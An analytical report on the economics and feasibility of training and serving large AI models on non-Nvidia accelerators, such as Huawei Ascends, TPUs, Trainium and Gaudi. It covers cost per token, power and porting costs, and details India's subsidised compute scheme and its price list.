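Huawei itself trained the first large models on its Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a model with 135 billion parameters, all of them active, trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascends. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as in the worked example. Huawei reported a utilisation of about 50%, higher than Meta's 38–43% for Llama 3. The model has no experts, which makes it easier to train efficiently because the chips don't have to send tokens to experts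 on other chips.

Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters and 39 billion active, was harder to train. Huawei's first attempt reached 18.9% utilisation on about 4,000 Ascends. The engineers then reorganised the traffic between experts, temporarily moved intermediate results into the servers' ordinary memory, and shifted busy experts between chips. Utilisation rose to 30.0% on about 6,000 Ascends, which processed 1.46 million tokens a second.

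Huawei processed about 240 tokens a second on each Ascend when it trained Pangu Ultra MoE. DeepSeek trained V3, which has nearly the same number of active parameters, at about 1,540 tokens a second on each H800, more than six times as fast. At Huawei's rate, 6,000 Ascends would take about four months to process 15 trillion tokens, while DeepSeek needed less than two months with a third as many chips. Part of the gap comes from DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic, and Huawei's simulations for Pangu Ultra MoE used the Ascend 910B, which has about half the computing power of a 910C. Still, tokens per second is a more informative comparison than utilisation, because companies count operations differently. If each token takes six operations per active parameter, Huawei's 30% utilisation would imply a peak of only 190 trillion operations a second for each chip, far below the 910B's usual rating,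 so Huawei probably counted attention operations as well.

Huawei later reported a 35% relative gain in training utilisation for a smaller model, in *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025). The model needed less memory, so the engineers could spread its experts over fewer chips and drop some of the memory-saving measures that had slowed the larger one. In July 2025 an anonymous group alleged that Huawei had derived this model from one of Alibaba's, which Huawei denied. Outsiders have few ways to check such claims or to confirm which hardware a company used.

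DeepSeek's experience in 2025 suggested that other developers might not be able to match Huawei's own results. DeepSeek tried to train R2, its planned successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but Epoch AI recounts that they could not complete a single training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. The Financial Times, which reported the failure that August, cited unstable performance, slow connections between chips and weak software.

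Companies other than Huawei have since trained large models on Chinese-made chips. In June 2026 Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, released LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* reports that training covered more than 35 trillion tokens and never had to return to an earlier checkpoint because of a problem with learning. Those figures imply at least 10²⁵ operations, about half of what outside analysts estimate for GPT-4. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) called it the largest model so far to complete full training on Chinese-made chips.

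The hardware behind LongCat-2.0 is less certain. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* attributes a figure of 50,000 chips to a company statement. However, a blog post, xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, says Meituan's official material gives neither the number nor the type of chip. Observers inferred that the chips were Ascend 910Cs from details such as 64 gigabytes of memory per die, which matches the 910C. If both the number and the type are right, the cluster was equivalent to about 40,000 H100s.

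Xing 4 is a clearer case, because China Telecom named the chip and said how many it used. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that in late November the company also streamed the status of more than 8,000 Ascend chips live for three days during training. The article adds that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has confirmed pretraining its Seed-OSS series of open models on Chinese chips.

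| Model | Active parameters | Chips | Tokens | Operations, by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Pangu Ultra (2025) | 135 billion | 8,192 Ascends | 13.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | 39 billion | About 6,000 Ascends | – | – |
| LongCat-2.0 (2026) | 48 billion | Reportedly 50,000, type unconfirmed | Over 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
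| Xing 4 (2026) | 17 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | – | – |

DeepSeek may soon try again with its next main model, according to a Chinese newspaper report based on industry sources and relayed in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). A success would be stronger evidence than any run so far that weaker chips can train large models, because DeepSeek's earlier attempt is the best-known failure.

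Developers have trained smaller models on other Chinese chips. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator trained on 224 K100 accelerators from the Chinese company Hygon. Together, these chips have the peak 16-bit computing power of about 44 H100s. Even with a cluster that small, the team needed help from the server maker's engineers and had to rework important parts of the model's code.

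### Models fine-tuned or only served on them

Post-training a finished model takes much less work than training one from scratch. In June 2026 a team led by Huawei post-trained the larger version of DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, cites the Shenzhen government's statement that the team used a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs and changed all the parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model and optimiser state would fill a fifth of the cluster's memory, so the run is a real test of the network and software. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) also covers full-parameter post-training of the V4 models on an Ascend SuperPoD. Neither source shows that Ascends could have trained V4 from scratch. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, judged that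 Chinese chipmakers were doing well at inference but still struggling with training.

Several models that their makers present as trained on Ascends also belong here. Chen and colleagues describe MindVL, their model for images and text, as trained "end-to-end" on Ascends. Its larger version started with the parameters of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia GPUs, and was then trained on 106 billion more tokens. This further training took less than 1% of the operations used to train V3.

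*Intern Lumina U2* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,024 Ascend 910Bs and about 1.05 trillion tokens to teach an existing 16-billion-parameter language model to understand and generate images. It repeated the recipe on 192 Nvidia GPUs but with only 650 billion tokens, so any difference in quality between the two versions may come from the amount of training rather than the chips. Because the model has only 1.4 billion active parameters, the Ascend run took about 9 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1/300 of the number in the worked example.

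Zhipu, another leading Chinese AI company, announced in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on Ascends. The part of GLM-Image that interprets prompts started from an earlier Zhipu language model. Zhipu presented Ascends and other Chinese chips as hardware for inference with GLM-5, its main language model of early 2026.

For some models, the public evidence covers only inference. People's Daily Online's *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026) reports that iFlytek developed Spark-X2.6, a 293-billion-parameter model, on "fully domestic" computing infrastructure, but the 10,000-chip cluster it mentions is for inference.

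### What TPUs and Trainium show

Google showed in 2022 that non-GPU chips can train leading models. It trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, on 6,144 fourth-generation TPUs and reported a utilisation of 46%. Each TPU had a peak of 275 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 312 trillion for Nvidia's A100.

Gemini 2.5, one of the most capable models of 2025, is an even better test. Google trained it on several pods, each containing 8,960 TPU v5p chips. Each chip has a peak of 459 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which is less than half the H100's peak and slightly below that of the weaker chip in the worked example. Google reported that the TPUs spent about 93% of the run computing, despite frequent faults. When part of a pod failed, training resumed on the remaining chips after tens of seconds, while a full restart would have taken ten minutes or more.

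Amazon's Trainium is a second case, with less published detail. In October 2025 Amazon said it had almost 500,000 Trainium2 chips running for Anthropic, which uses them to train and run its Claude models. Their combined peak throughput is equivalent to that of about 340,000 H100s. Anthropic also uses TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and it does not usually say which chips trained which model, so outsiders cannot calculate how efficient Trainium was. Anthropic's engineers write low-level code for Trainium and advise Amazon on the design of later versions.

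Memory shortages therefore hold Huawei back in training more than weak chips do, because they limit how many chips it can make. Huawei has a strong network and is improving its software. Google and Amazon can have their chips made in large numbers at TSMC, with HBM from the leading suppliers. They also had years to develop networks and software, and their engineers work directly with the people who train the models. A country that rents TPUs or Trainium benefits from that work, but it would have to repeat most of it to design its own chip.

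### Training on mixed chips

A country that buys whatever it can get may end up with several kinds of accelerator. If a training run gives them equal shares of the work, they all run at the speed of the slowest. Pairing a chip of 370 trillion operations a second with one of 120 trillion then gives 240 trillion in total, about half their combined capacity. Giving the faster chip three times as much work solves most of the problem in principle, but the software then has to divide the model unevenly, and the two chips need compatible ways of exchanging data.

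Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, published the most detailed account. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes Ling-Plus, a model with 290 billion parameters, 28.8 billion of them active. Ant trained it on 9 trillion tokens using five kinds of accelerator, which the report labels A to E. Their specifications suggest that C was Nvidia's A100 or A800, D the H100 or H800, and E the H20, while A resembles Huawei's 910B.

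Ant put the cost of training on a trillion tokens at 6.35 million yuan with device D and 5.08 million, or 20% less, with a lower-performance system. Its hourly price of 27.5 yuan for device D implies about 231,000 hours of use and a utilisation of around 21%. If the cheaper system consisted only of device A, its utilisation was about 18%. On these figures, the weaker hardware achieved almost as large a share of its peak performance as Nvidia's did, though neither share was especially high.

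Ant seems mainly to have moved the run from one cluster to another, instead of combining all five kinds of chip in every step. Moving it caused problems because each kind of chip rounds numbers slightly differently, and over a long run these differences could add up and noticeably change the results. Ant's engineers had to match the basic operations across platforms and build tools that detected faults and restarted the run automatically.

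To reduce waiting, Ant also let groups of chips work independently for a while before combining their results. Fast groups can complete more steps in the same time, and the software ignores any group whose results look abnormal. Ant estimated that this would be up to 66% faster on a large cluster than waiting for every chip at each step.

Different types of chips can also work together on the same training step. In May 2025, Chinese researchers reported using a system called H2 to train a 100-billion-parameter model on more than 1,000 chips of several types. Training was up to 16% faster than they expected from each type working separately, because H2 gave the chips with the most memory the parts of the model that needed it. This is a good result for a test, but no company appears to have trained a leading model this way.

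### Training at distant sites

Distance causes a similar problem, because links between cities are much slower than those inside a data centre. Suppose the training run in the worked example is split between two sites, and the model has 671 billion total parameters. At 16 bits each, the gradients take up 1.3 terabytes, which an 800-gigabit-per-second link takes about 13 seconds to send. If each step covers 60 million tokens, the 10,000 weaker chips compute it in about 9 seconds, so they would be idle for part of each step even if the transfer overlapped fully with computation.

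Google avoids the problem by using very fast links. It trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centres and combined the results at every step. PaLM trained 1.95 times as fast on two pods joined by an ordinary data-centre network as it did on one pod.

Sites with slower links have to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then average the changes. If they did this every 100 steps, the 13-second transfer in the example would add only 0.13 seconds per step on average. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this method in 2024 to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, with up to 112 H100s on three continents. The chips spent 83% of their time computing, compared with 96% when all of them were in the United States.

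That run took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than 2% of the worked example, and each server held a complete copy of the model. A 671-billion-parameter model would need a sizeable cluster at every site just to hold a copy. Averaging less often can also slightly reduce how much the model learns from each token. India's subsidised accelerators, which come from many suppliers, are therefore probably more useful for many separate fine-tuning jobs than for one very large run.

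## What the alternatives cost

A cheap chip can be an expensive way to get work done. Its owner also has to pay for electricity, a building, a network and staff, and most of these costs continue when the chip is idle or waiting for data. The full cost is:

cost of useful work = (purchase price ÷ lifetime + power + building + network + staff) ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × share of hours in use)

The first bracket is the cost of an average hour, and the second is the useful work done in that hour. If peak speed is in petaflops, the result is the cost of a petaflop-hour, the work done in one hour at 1 petaflop.

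The table compares two imaginary chips with the same peak speed of 1 petaflop and a lifetime of four years.

| | Standard chip | Cheap chip |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| Purchase price per hour | $0.86 | $0.43 |
| Power, building, network and staff per hour | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 25% |
| Share of hours in use | 80% | 80% |
| Cost per useful petaflop-hour | $4.55 | $5.14 |

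The cheaper chip costs half as much to buy as the standard chip, but doing the same work on it costs 13% more. It would need 28% utilisation to match the standard chip's cost for that work. Even if the chip were free, it would need more than 16% utilisation because of its running costs.

Idle time matters as much. If the standard chip were in use for 40% of the hours instead of 80%, each hour of its work would cost twice as much. Renting by the hour leaves this risk with the owner.

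### India's price list

For a renter, the hourly price replaces the first bracket. IndiaAI's *Price Calculator* lists hourly prices in one market for 15 kinds of accelerator from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon. The table uses the calculator's October 2026 prices (₹100 is a little over $1) and manufacturers' peak rates for 16-bit arithmetic on dense matrices. The last three columns show the price of a petaflop-hour at peak speed, the hourly price per terabyte per second of memory bandwidth, and the price of a petaflop-hour with a 12-month reservation.

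| Chip | ₹ per hour, on demand | Peak 16-bit rate (petaflops) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | ₹ per petaflop-hour | ₹ per TB/s | ₹ per petaflop-hour, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 153 | 1.835 | 3.7 | 83 | 41 | 64 |
| Google TPU v6e | 114.94 | 0.918 | 1.64 | 125 | 70 | 95 |
| Nvidia B200 | 290.7 | 2.25 | 8 | 129 | 36 | 112 |
| AMD MI325X | 169.2 | 1.307 | 6 | 129 | 28 | 65 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 57.6 | 0.432 | 2.45 | 133 | 24 | 79 |
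| Nvidia H200 SXM | 140 | 0.989 | 4.8 | 142 | 29 | 101 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 153 | 0.989 | 3.35 | 155 | 46 | 118 |
| Amazon Trainium, first generation, in sets of 16 | 59.06 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 311 | 72 | 311 |

Hourly prices vary fivefold, but six of the eight chips cost between ₹125 and ₹155 per petaflop-hour. The Gaudi 2 costs only ₹57.6 an hour, mainly because it is slow. The TPU v6e, Google's sixth-generation chip, costs 19% less per petaflop-hour than the H100. That saving disappears if the H100 runs at 40% utilisation and the TPU at 32%, which could easily happen to a team that is new to TPUs.

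Trainium costs at least twice as much as most of the other alternatives. A Trainium chip rented on its own costs ₹130.21 an hour, more than twice the per-chip price in a set of 16.

Gaudi 3 is the cheapest for 16-bit arithmetic. It costs the same to rent as the H100 for every rental period, although its peak 16-bit speed is nearly twice as high, so the bidder may have copied the H100's price. It loses this advantage in 8-bit arithmetic because the H100 doubles its speed and Gaudi 3 doesn't. A petaflop-hour then costs ₹77 on the H100 and ₹83 on Gaudi 3.

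The order changes for decode, which is usually limited by memory bandwidth. Gaudi 2 and the MI325X are the best value, while the TPU v6e costs about three times as much as Gaudi 2. A 12-month reservation changes the order again because it halves the MI325X's price but cuts the B200's by only 14% and doesn't lower Trainium's.

Memory capacity can matter more than either measure. Using the sizes IndiaAI offers, enough memory for the 671 gigabytes of DeepSeek-R1 costs:

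- ₹461 an hour with eight Gaudi 2s.
- ₹677 with four MI325Xs.
- ₹1,163 with four B200s.
- ₹2,448 with two servers of eight H100s, since one server is slightly too small.
- ₹3,071 with 24 TPU v6es, which have only 32 gigabytes each.

The Gaudi 2s would be slow and leave little memory for users' conversations, but they could be the cheapest way to run such a large model for a service with few users.

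### How far to trust the Indian prices

These prices are the lowest bids in a public scheme, not market rates. Officials told Business Standard that the government subsidises the prices and that companies will have to charge other customers more. They also said demand in India was too low, so the government will buy five years of use from the winners of the latest round.

Some of the listed prices are odd. The PCIe version of the H100 costs ₹252 an hour, 65% more than the faster SXM version. The H200 costs less than the H100, although it has the same arithmetic speed and more memory. The price cuts are also suspiciously uniform. The H100 SXM, MI325X and Gaudi 2 all became exactly 10% cheaper after January 2025. The B200 cost ₹323 in March 2026, according to IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*, and has also fallen by exactly 10%, although memory and accelerator prices were rising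 worldwide that year.

PIB, the Indian government's press office, published the winning bids of January 2025 beside what it called market prices, which were ₹480 an hour for an H100 SXM and ₹251 for an MI325X. At those prices, the same amount of arithmetic cost 2.5 times as much on the H100 as on the MI325X, compared with 1.2 times in the winning bids. The narrow range in the table may therefore result from the bidding, and a country without such a scheme could find larger differences. But the market prices are doubtful, because PIB lists eight H100s at ₹11,208, or ₹1,401 each, nearly three times its price for one.

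### The Ascend 950DT against the B300

Huawei's chips are not on India's list, so they have to be compared on purchase price. Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, half that of Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar and the same bandwidth per dollar.

The result depends heavily on the assumed price. Tom's Hardware said Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, which averages $8,000 per chip using Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips. The 950DT probably costs more, because that average includes the cheaper 950PR and may not reflect the 60% price rise Huawei later announced for the 950DT. If Epoch AI's $20,000 was the price before the rise, the 950DT would now cost $32,000.

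| Price of the 950DT | B300's 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, relative to the 950DT | B300's bandwidth per dollar, relative to the 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 1.4 times | 0.4 times |
| $20,000 | 3.4 times | Equal |
| $32,000 | 5.4 times | 1.6 times |

At all three prices the B300 is better value for arithmetic. For decode, the answer depends on a price that Huawei has not published.

### Measured cost per token

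Peak speed per dollar leaves out utilisation. Benchmarks of real output account for it, but their results depend on the model, the software and how fast each user gets an answer.

*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, reports the first outside tests of Google's seventh-generation TPU. SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a public benchmark that measures how many tokens a chip processes each second and divides the chip's estimated hourly cost of ownership by that rate. The test used Qwen3.5, a Chinese model with 397 billion parameters, at 8-bit precision, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The table gives the cost per million tokens, including both prompts and answers. The figures for 20 tokens a second are calculated from the published speeds and cost ratios.

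| Speed for each user | TPU, seventh generation | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens a second | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
| 100 tokens a second | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |

The TPU's advantage comes mostly from its price. At 20 tokens a second per user, it processed only 5% more tokens than the Nvidia chips, and at most other speeds it processed fewer. The published ratios imply hourly costs of about $1.21 for the TPU, $1.73 for the B200 and $2.26 for the B300. TPU users also waited longer for the first token, 5.4 seconds on average compared with 3.8 on the B200.

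Those hourly costs are for a very large buyer. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* separates the cost of running a chip for its designer from the cost for a customer, and puts Google's own cost at $1.03 an hour. A ministry that rents a few hundred chips will pay much more than either figure. At IndiaAI's price, a fully loaded B200 would process a million tokens for about ₹9 (10 cents), nearly twice the cost in the table.

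The test also left out two of Nvidia's strengths, speculative decoding and 4-bit arithmetic, which loses some quality and which this TPU does not support. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, which covers set-ups that use these methods where available, a B200 served the same model at 200 tokens a second per user for about $0.11 per million tokens. That is twice the speed of the TPU in the table's second row, for 40% less. Ibarra and colleagues expect the TPU to catch up once Google releases more of its own software to customers, but nobody has shown this yet.

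Whether AMD's chips cost less per token than Nvidia's also depends on the speed each user needs. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026), a comparison from a technology-testing company, found rental prices of $4.71 an hour for the MI355X and $7.80 for the B200. The AMD chip produced 1.42 to 2.15 times as many tokens per dollar on three models. On one of them, Kimi K2.6, it was 14% slower than the B200 and produced more tokens per dollar only because of its lower price. TensorWave, a cloud company that specialises in AMD chips, hosted the AMD tests. But SemiAnalysis found that at 200 tokens a second per user, the MI355X cost about three times as much per token as the B200 on MiniMax M3, and it could not reach that speed on two other models.

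Fast answers are expensive on any GPU because they require small batches. In one set-up in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the output of each GPU from 5,900 to 200 tokens a second, so each token cost about 30 times as much. A country that mainly processes documents overnight can accept slow answers and get far more output from cheap chips than one that wants a fast coding assistant.

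Software can matter more than the choice of chip. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, 2026) reports that predicting several tokens at once cut the cost on Nvidia's GB300 from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens, at 150 tokens a second per user. Vendors can therefore choose settings that favour their own chips. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* objects that Nvidia's published comparison used 4-bit numbers and predicted three extra tokens at a time. With 8-bit numbers and no prediction, AMD says, its chip is clearly cheaper than the GB300 for busy services at 60 or more tokens a second per user. Both companies used SemiAnalysis's data.

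Older TPUs did much worse on cost than the current one. Aigazine reports Artificial Analysis results for Llama 3.3 70B at 30 tokens a second: $1.06 per million tokens on the H100, $2.24 on AMD's MI300X and $5.13 on the TPU v6e. These figures are based on rental prices and come from an undated secondary report. The ranking is still a useful warning, because the v6e is one of the cheapest chips on India's list per unit of arithmetic and one of the most expensive per unit of bandwidth.

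Trainium is harder to judge. SemiAnalysis has estimated Trainium3's performance and cost of ownership, but there seems to be no public independent measurement of its cost per token.

### DeepSeek's 118 yuan an hour

An Ascend 950DT earns DeepSeek 117.9 yuan ($17.60) an hour and a "competitor" card earns 318.1 yuan, according to 赵 (2026) in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*. 赵 infers from DeepSeek's code that the competitor card is Nvidia's B200 or GB200.

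DeepSeek's figure of 118 yuan per Huawei Ascend card per hour is revenue, not cost, and it depends on what DeepSeek charges. 财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) notes that DeepSeek calculated it from its off-peak prices. Peak prices are twice as high, so the same card doing the same work would earn about 236 yuan an hour at peak times but cost no more to run.

Revenue also depends on what users send. 大G看科技 (2026) notes in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* that 97.2% of the input repeated text the system had already processed and stored. DeepSeek charges 0.02 yuan per million tokens for such text and 1 yuan for new text. The commentator calculates that a fully loaded card earns about 159 yuan an hour from that mix, but would earn 94 if all the input were new. These figures are rough because the commentator leaves out what DeepSeek charges for the model's answers.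 The data also cover just two hours on 1 December, and DeepSeek assumed a load of 80%.

DeepSeek has not disclosed what it pays for an Ascend chip. At Epoch AI's assumed price, the chip would cost $0.57 an hour spread over four years, so even with generous allowances for other costs, the card would earn far more than it costs. But real income may be lower than the published figure. DeepSeek made a similar calculation in early 2025, when it estimated daily revenue of $562,027 and costs of $87,072, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H800. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* reported that, according to the company, actual revenue was substantially lower because it charged for only some of its services.

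DeepSeek applied the same prices to both cards, so the ratio between the two amounts suggests that the Ascend probably did about 37% as much paid work as the Nvidia card. That is lower than the 46% implied by DeepSeek's October figure for a GPU. At 37%, the Ascend is cheaper only if its full hourly cost is less than 37% of the Nvidia card's. If the Nvidia card costs $40,000, the Ascend has to cost less than about $14,800, assuming its running costs are lower in the same proportion. If the Ascend cost $20,000, its hardware cost per token would be 35% higher than the Nvidia card's. The comparison is partly theoretical for a Chinese company, because US rules prevent it from buying the Nvidia card.

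### Power

Electricity adds little to the cost of each token. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* models a fleet of 16,000 Ascends in CloudMatrix systems. Running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the fleet would draw about 23 megawatts and process about 24 trillion tokens a day, counting prompts and answers. Dividing power by tokens per second gives 0.08 joules per token. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million tokens would cost about a quarter of a cent. The larger V4 model would need 0.29 joules per token, or 0.8 cents per million tokens. These are modelled figures, and a lightly loaded fleet would use much more energy per token.

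Over a chip's lifetime, however, electricity is a significant cost, especially for inefficient chips. SemiAnalysis's 2025 estimates of whole-system power work out to 1.9 kilowatts per petaflop of peak 16-bit arithmetic for the Ascend 910C and 0.8 for Nvidia's GB200. The table shows the electricity cost of a petaflop-hour at peak speed.

| Electricity price per kilowatt-hour | Ascend 910C | Nvidia GB200 | Difference |
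|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 5.6 cents | 2.4 cents | 3.2 cents |
| 10 cents | 18.7 cents | 8.1 cents | 10.6 cents |
| 20 cents | 37.3 cents | 16.1 cents | 21.2 cents |

If a GB200 chip costs $40,000 and lasts four years, its purchase price works out to about 46 cents per petaflop-hour. When electricity costs 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power an Ascend uses adds 7% of that price, which a modest discount on the chip would cover. At 20 cents, it adds 46%. Inefficient chips are therefore much more practical where electricity is very cheap than in most of Europe or Japan. DeepSeek is building its data centre for 160,000 Ascends in Inner Mongolia, which has some of China's cheapest power. TechNode (2026) describes the whole project as gigawatt-scale.

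The cost of the building, cooling and grid connection also grows with power demand, and cheap electricity doesn't reduce it. If these cost $10 million per megawatt and last 15 years, they add about 14 cents per petaflop-hour for the Ascend and 6 cents for the GB200. Where grid capacity is fixed, using less efficient chips also limits how much computing power a country can build. A site with 100 megawatts for computing could run Ascend 910Cs with a combined peak of about 54,000 petaflops, or GB200s with 124,000.

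Non-GPU chips can be as energy-efficient as GPUs. According to XPU.pub, Google's seventh-generation TPU needs about as much power as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200. The two also have similar peak 8-bit speeds, so electricity should make little difference to a choice between them.

### Spreading the cost of porting

Moving a model to a new chip costs about the same for a small fleet as for a large one:

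porting cost per chip-hour = cost of the engineering work ÷ (number of chips × hours of use)

Suppose a team of five engineers costs $1 million a year and spends all its time keeping models running on an unfamiliar chip. If every chip runs all year, the team adds $7.13 an hour to the cost of each chip in a 16-chip server, 11 cents in a fleet of 1,000 and less than a tenth of a cent in a fleet of 160,000. If each of these chips saves 40 cents an hour, the fleet needs about 285 of them to cover the team's cost.

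A single port can cost much less. Ibarra and colleagues report that preparing Qwen3.5 for the new TPU software took hundreds of engineering hours. At $150 an hour, 500 hours would cost $75,000, which a fleet of 285 chips would recover in about a month. The cost varies with how well a model's matrices fit the TPU's grid. A model that fits well may need only weeks of tuning, but one that fits poorly needs new low-level code before it can match Nvidia's performance. The cost also recurs with each new model, so a country that wants every leading open model soon after its release will pay it several times a year.

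Sharing code lowers adaptation costs. An analyst quoted by Chu said that DeepSeek's free Ascend software would greatly cut these costs for small and medium-sized teams. That is likely for teams with recent Ascends that use the same model as DeepSeek. The savings will be smaller for others, such as Yu, whose single server of older Ascends needed twelve changes to the serving software. A government can get a similar benefit by having its universities, ministries and start-ups use the same few chips and models, so that they can reuse each other's work. Buying small numbers of many kinds of chip raises adaptation costs, even if each purchase was the cheapest on offer.

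## Countries that buy or rent a mix of accelerators

Few governments that are short of Nvidia GPUs can design their own chips. Most instead buy or rent accelerators from several vendors, so that their companies and researchers can keep working if one vendor is refused an export licence, raises its prices or runs short of chips.

Using a mix of accelerators protects a country only from problems that the vendors don't share. AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon set their own prices and have their own delivery queues, so a country that can buy from all four can avoid one company's price rise or backlog. But all four rely on TSMC for their main AI chips, buy HBM from the same few suppliers and fall under the same US licensing rules. A mix of American chips is therefore little help against a change in US policy or a worldwide memory shortage.

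A mixed fleet is also harder to keep busy. Each kind of chip needs its own software, so idle chips of one kind can't run jobs waiting for another. A data centre with 1,000 chips in four incompatible groups of 250 can't run a job that needs 300, even when every chip is idle.

### How India's scheme works

India has gone furthest with this approach. Its IndiaAI Mission has a five-year budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.1 billion). It mostly signs up private cloud companies and pays part of their customers' bills instead of buying chips. Yotta's Sunil Gupta, quoted in Outlook Business' *Yotta to Provide Over 9,000 GPUs in Support of India AI Mission*, said the government had left the investment risk to the providers.

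MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), a press release from India's IT ministry, sets out the terms:

1. Companies bid an hourly price for each kind of chip they offer.
2. The lowest bidder for each kind joins the scheme first. Other bidders may join if they match that price.
3. The arrangement lasts 36 months, and the two sides can extend it by 12.
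4. Start-ups, researchers and public bodies apply for time, and the mission pays up to 40% of the cost.

Companies can also bid in later quarters, but only at or below the existing price, according to a ministry answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. Outlook Business reported in *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* that the subsidy is 100% for companies building large general-purpose models.

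These rules explain the uniform 10% price cuts on India's list. The winning bids in Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) show that Cyfuture set the new prices for the H100 SXM, the MI325X and the Gaudi 2, although it offers only 168 H100s in total. A small supplier can set a price that much larger ones have to match, which is good for users but gives the larger suppliers less reason to install chips quickly.

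### What is on the list

The first two rounds produced 34,333 chips. A third added 3,850, including the first 1,050 Google TPUs, according to ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*. In March 2026 a minister told parliament the total was 38,231, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). An undated official IndiaAI list has 45,081. The table groups the chips on that list by maker and uses manufacturers' peak rates to estimate each maker's share of the computing power.

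| Maker | Chips | Units | Share of units | Share of peak 16-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 16,496 H100, 8,192 B200, 7,916 H200, 4,257 others | 36,861 | 82% | 86% |
| Google | TPU v6e | 5,548 | 12% | 10% |
| AMD | 656 MI325X, 568 MI300X | 1,224 | 3% | 3% |
| Amazon | 800 Inferentia2, 400 Trainium | 1,200 | 3% | 0.4% |
| Intel | 128 Gaudi 2, 120 Gaudi 3 | 248 | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Non-GPU accelerators make up 15.5% of India's accelerator units and 11% of their arithmetic capacity. The share was probably nearer 7% of units when the total was about 38,000. Nearly all the non-GPU accelerators are TPUs, which Google's cloud division supplies through two Indian resellers, Ishan Infotech and Sify. Almost all of India's other accelerators come from Nvidia and AMD.

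Support costs more per chip when a country has only a few chips of one type. A support team costing $1 million a year would add 46 cents (about ₹44) to the hourly cost of each of the 248 Intel Gaudis, even if they all ran all year, and a Gaudi 2 rents for only ₹57.6 an hour. The same team would add 2 cents to the hourly cost of each TPU, because there are more of them.

The choice of operators is also narrower than the list suggests. Fourteen companies appear on it, but Yotta accounts for 39% of the chips and, because it offers all the B200s, about 53% of the computing power. Nine of the other companies each have fewer than 800 H100s and H200s. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research and development company at the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, that much of the hardware suits inference better than training leading models. The list doesn't really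 support this, since 72% of the units are H100s, H200s or B200s. The bigger obstacle to training is probably that so many of them are in small, separate clusters.

### Who has used it

The list counts chips that suppliers have promised, whether or not they have installed them. Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission* found in 2025 that companies had installed about half of the chips then listed. Yotta had installed half of its share. Jio Platforms was still buying its Nvidia and AMD chips, and CtrlS had produced purchase orders but no confirmation that its GPUs were installed.

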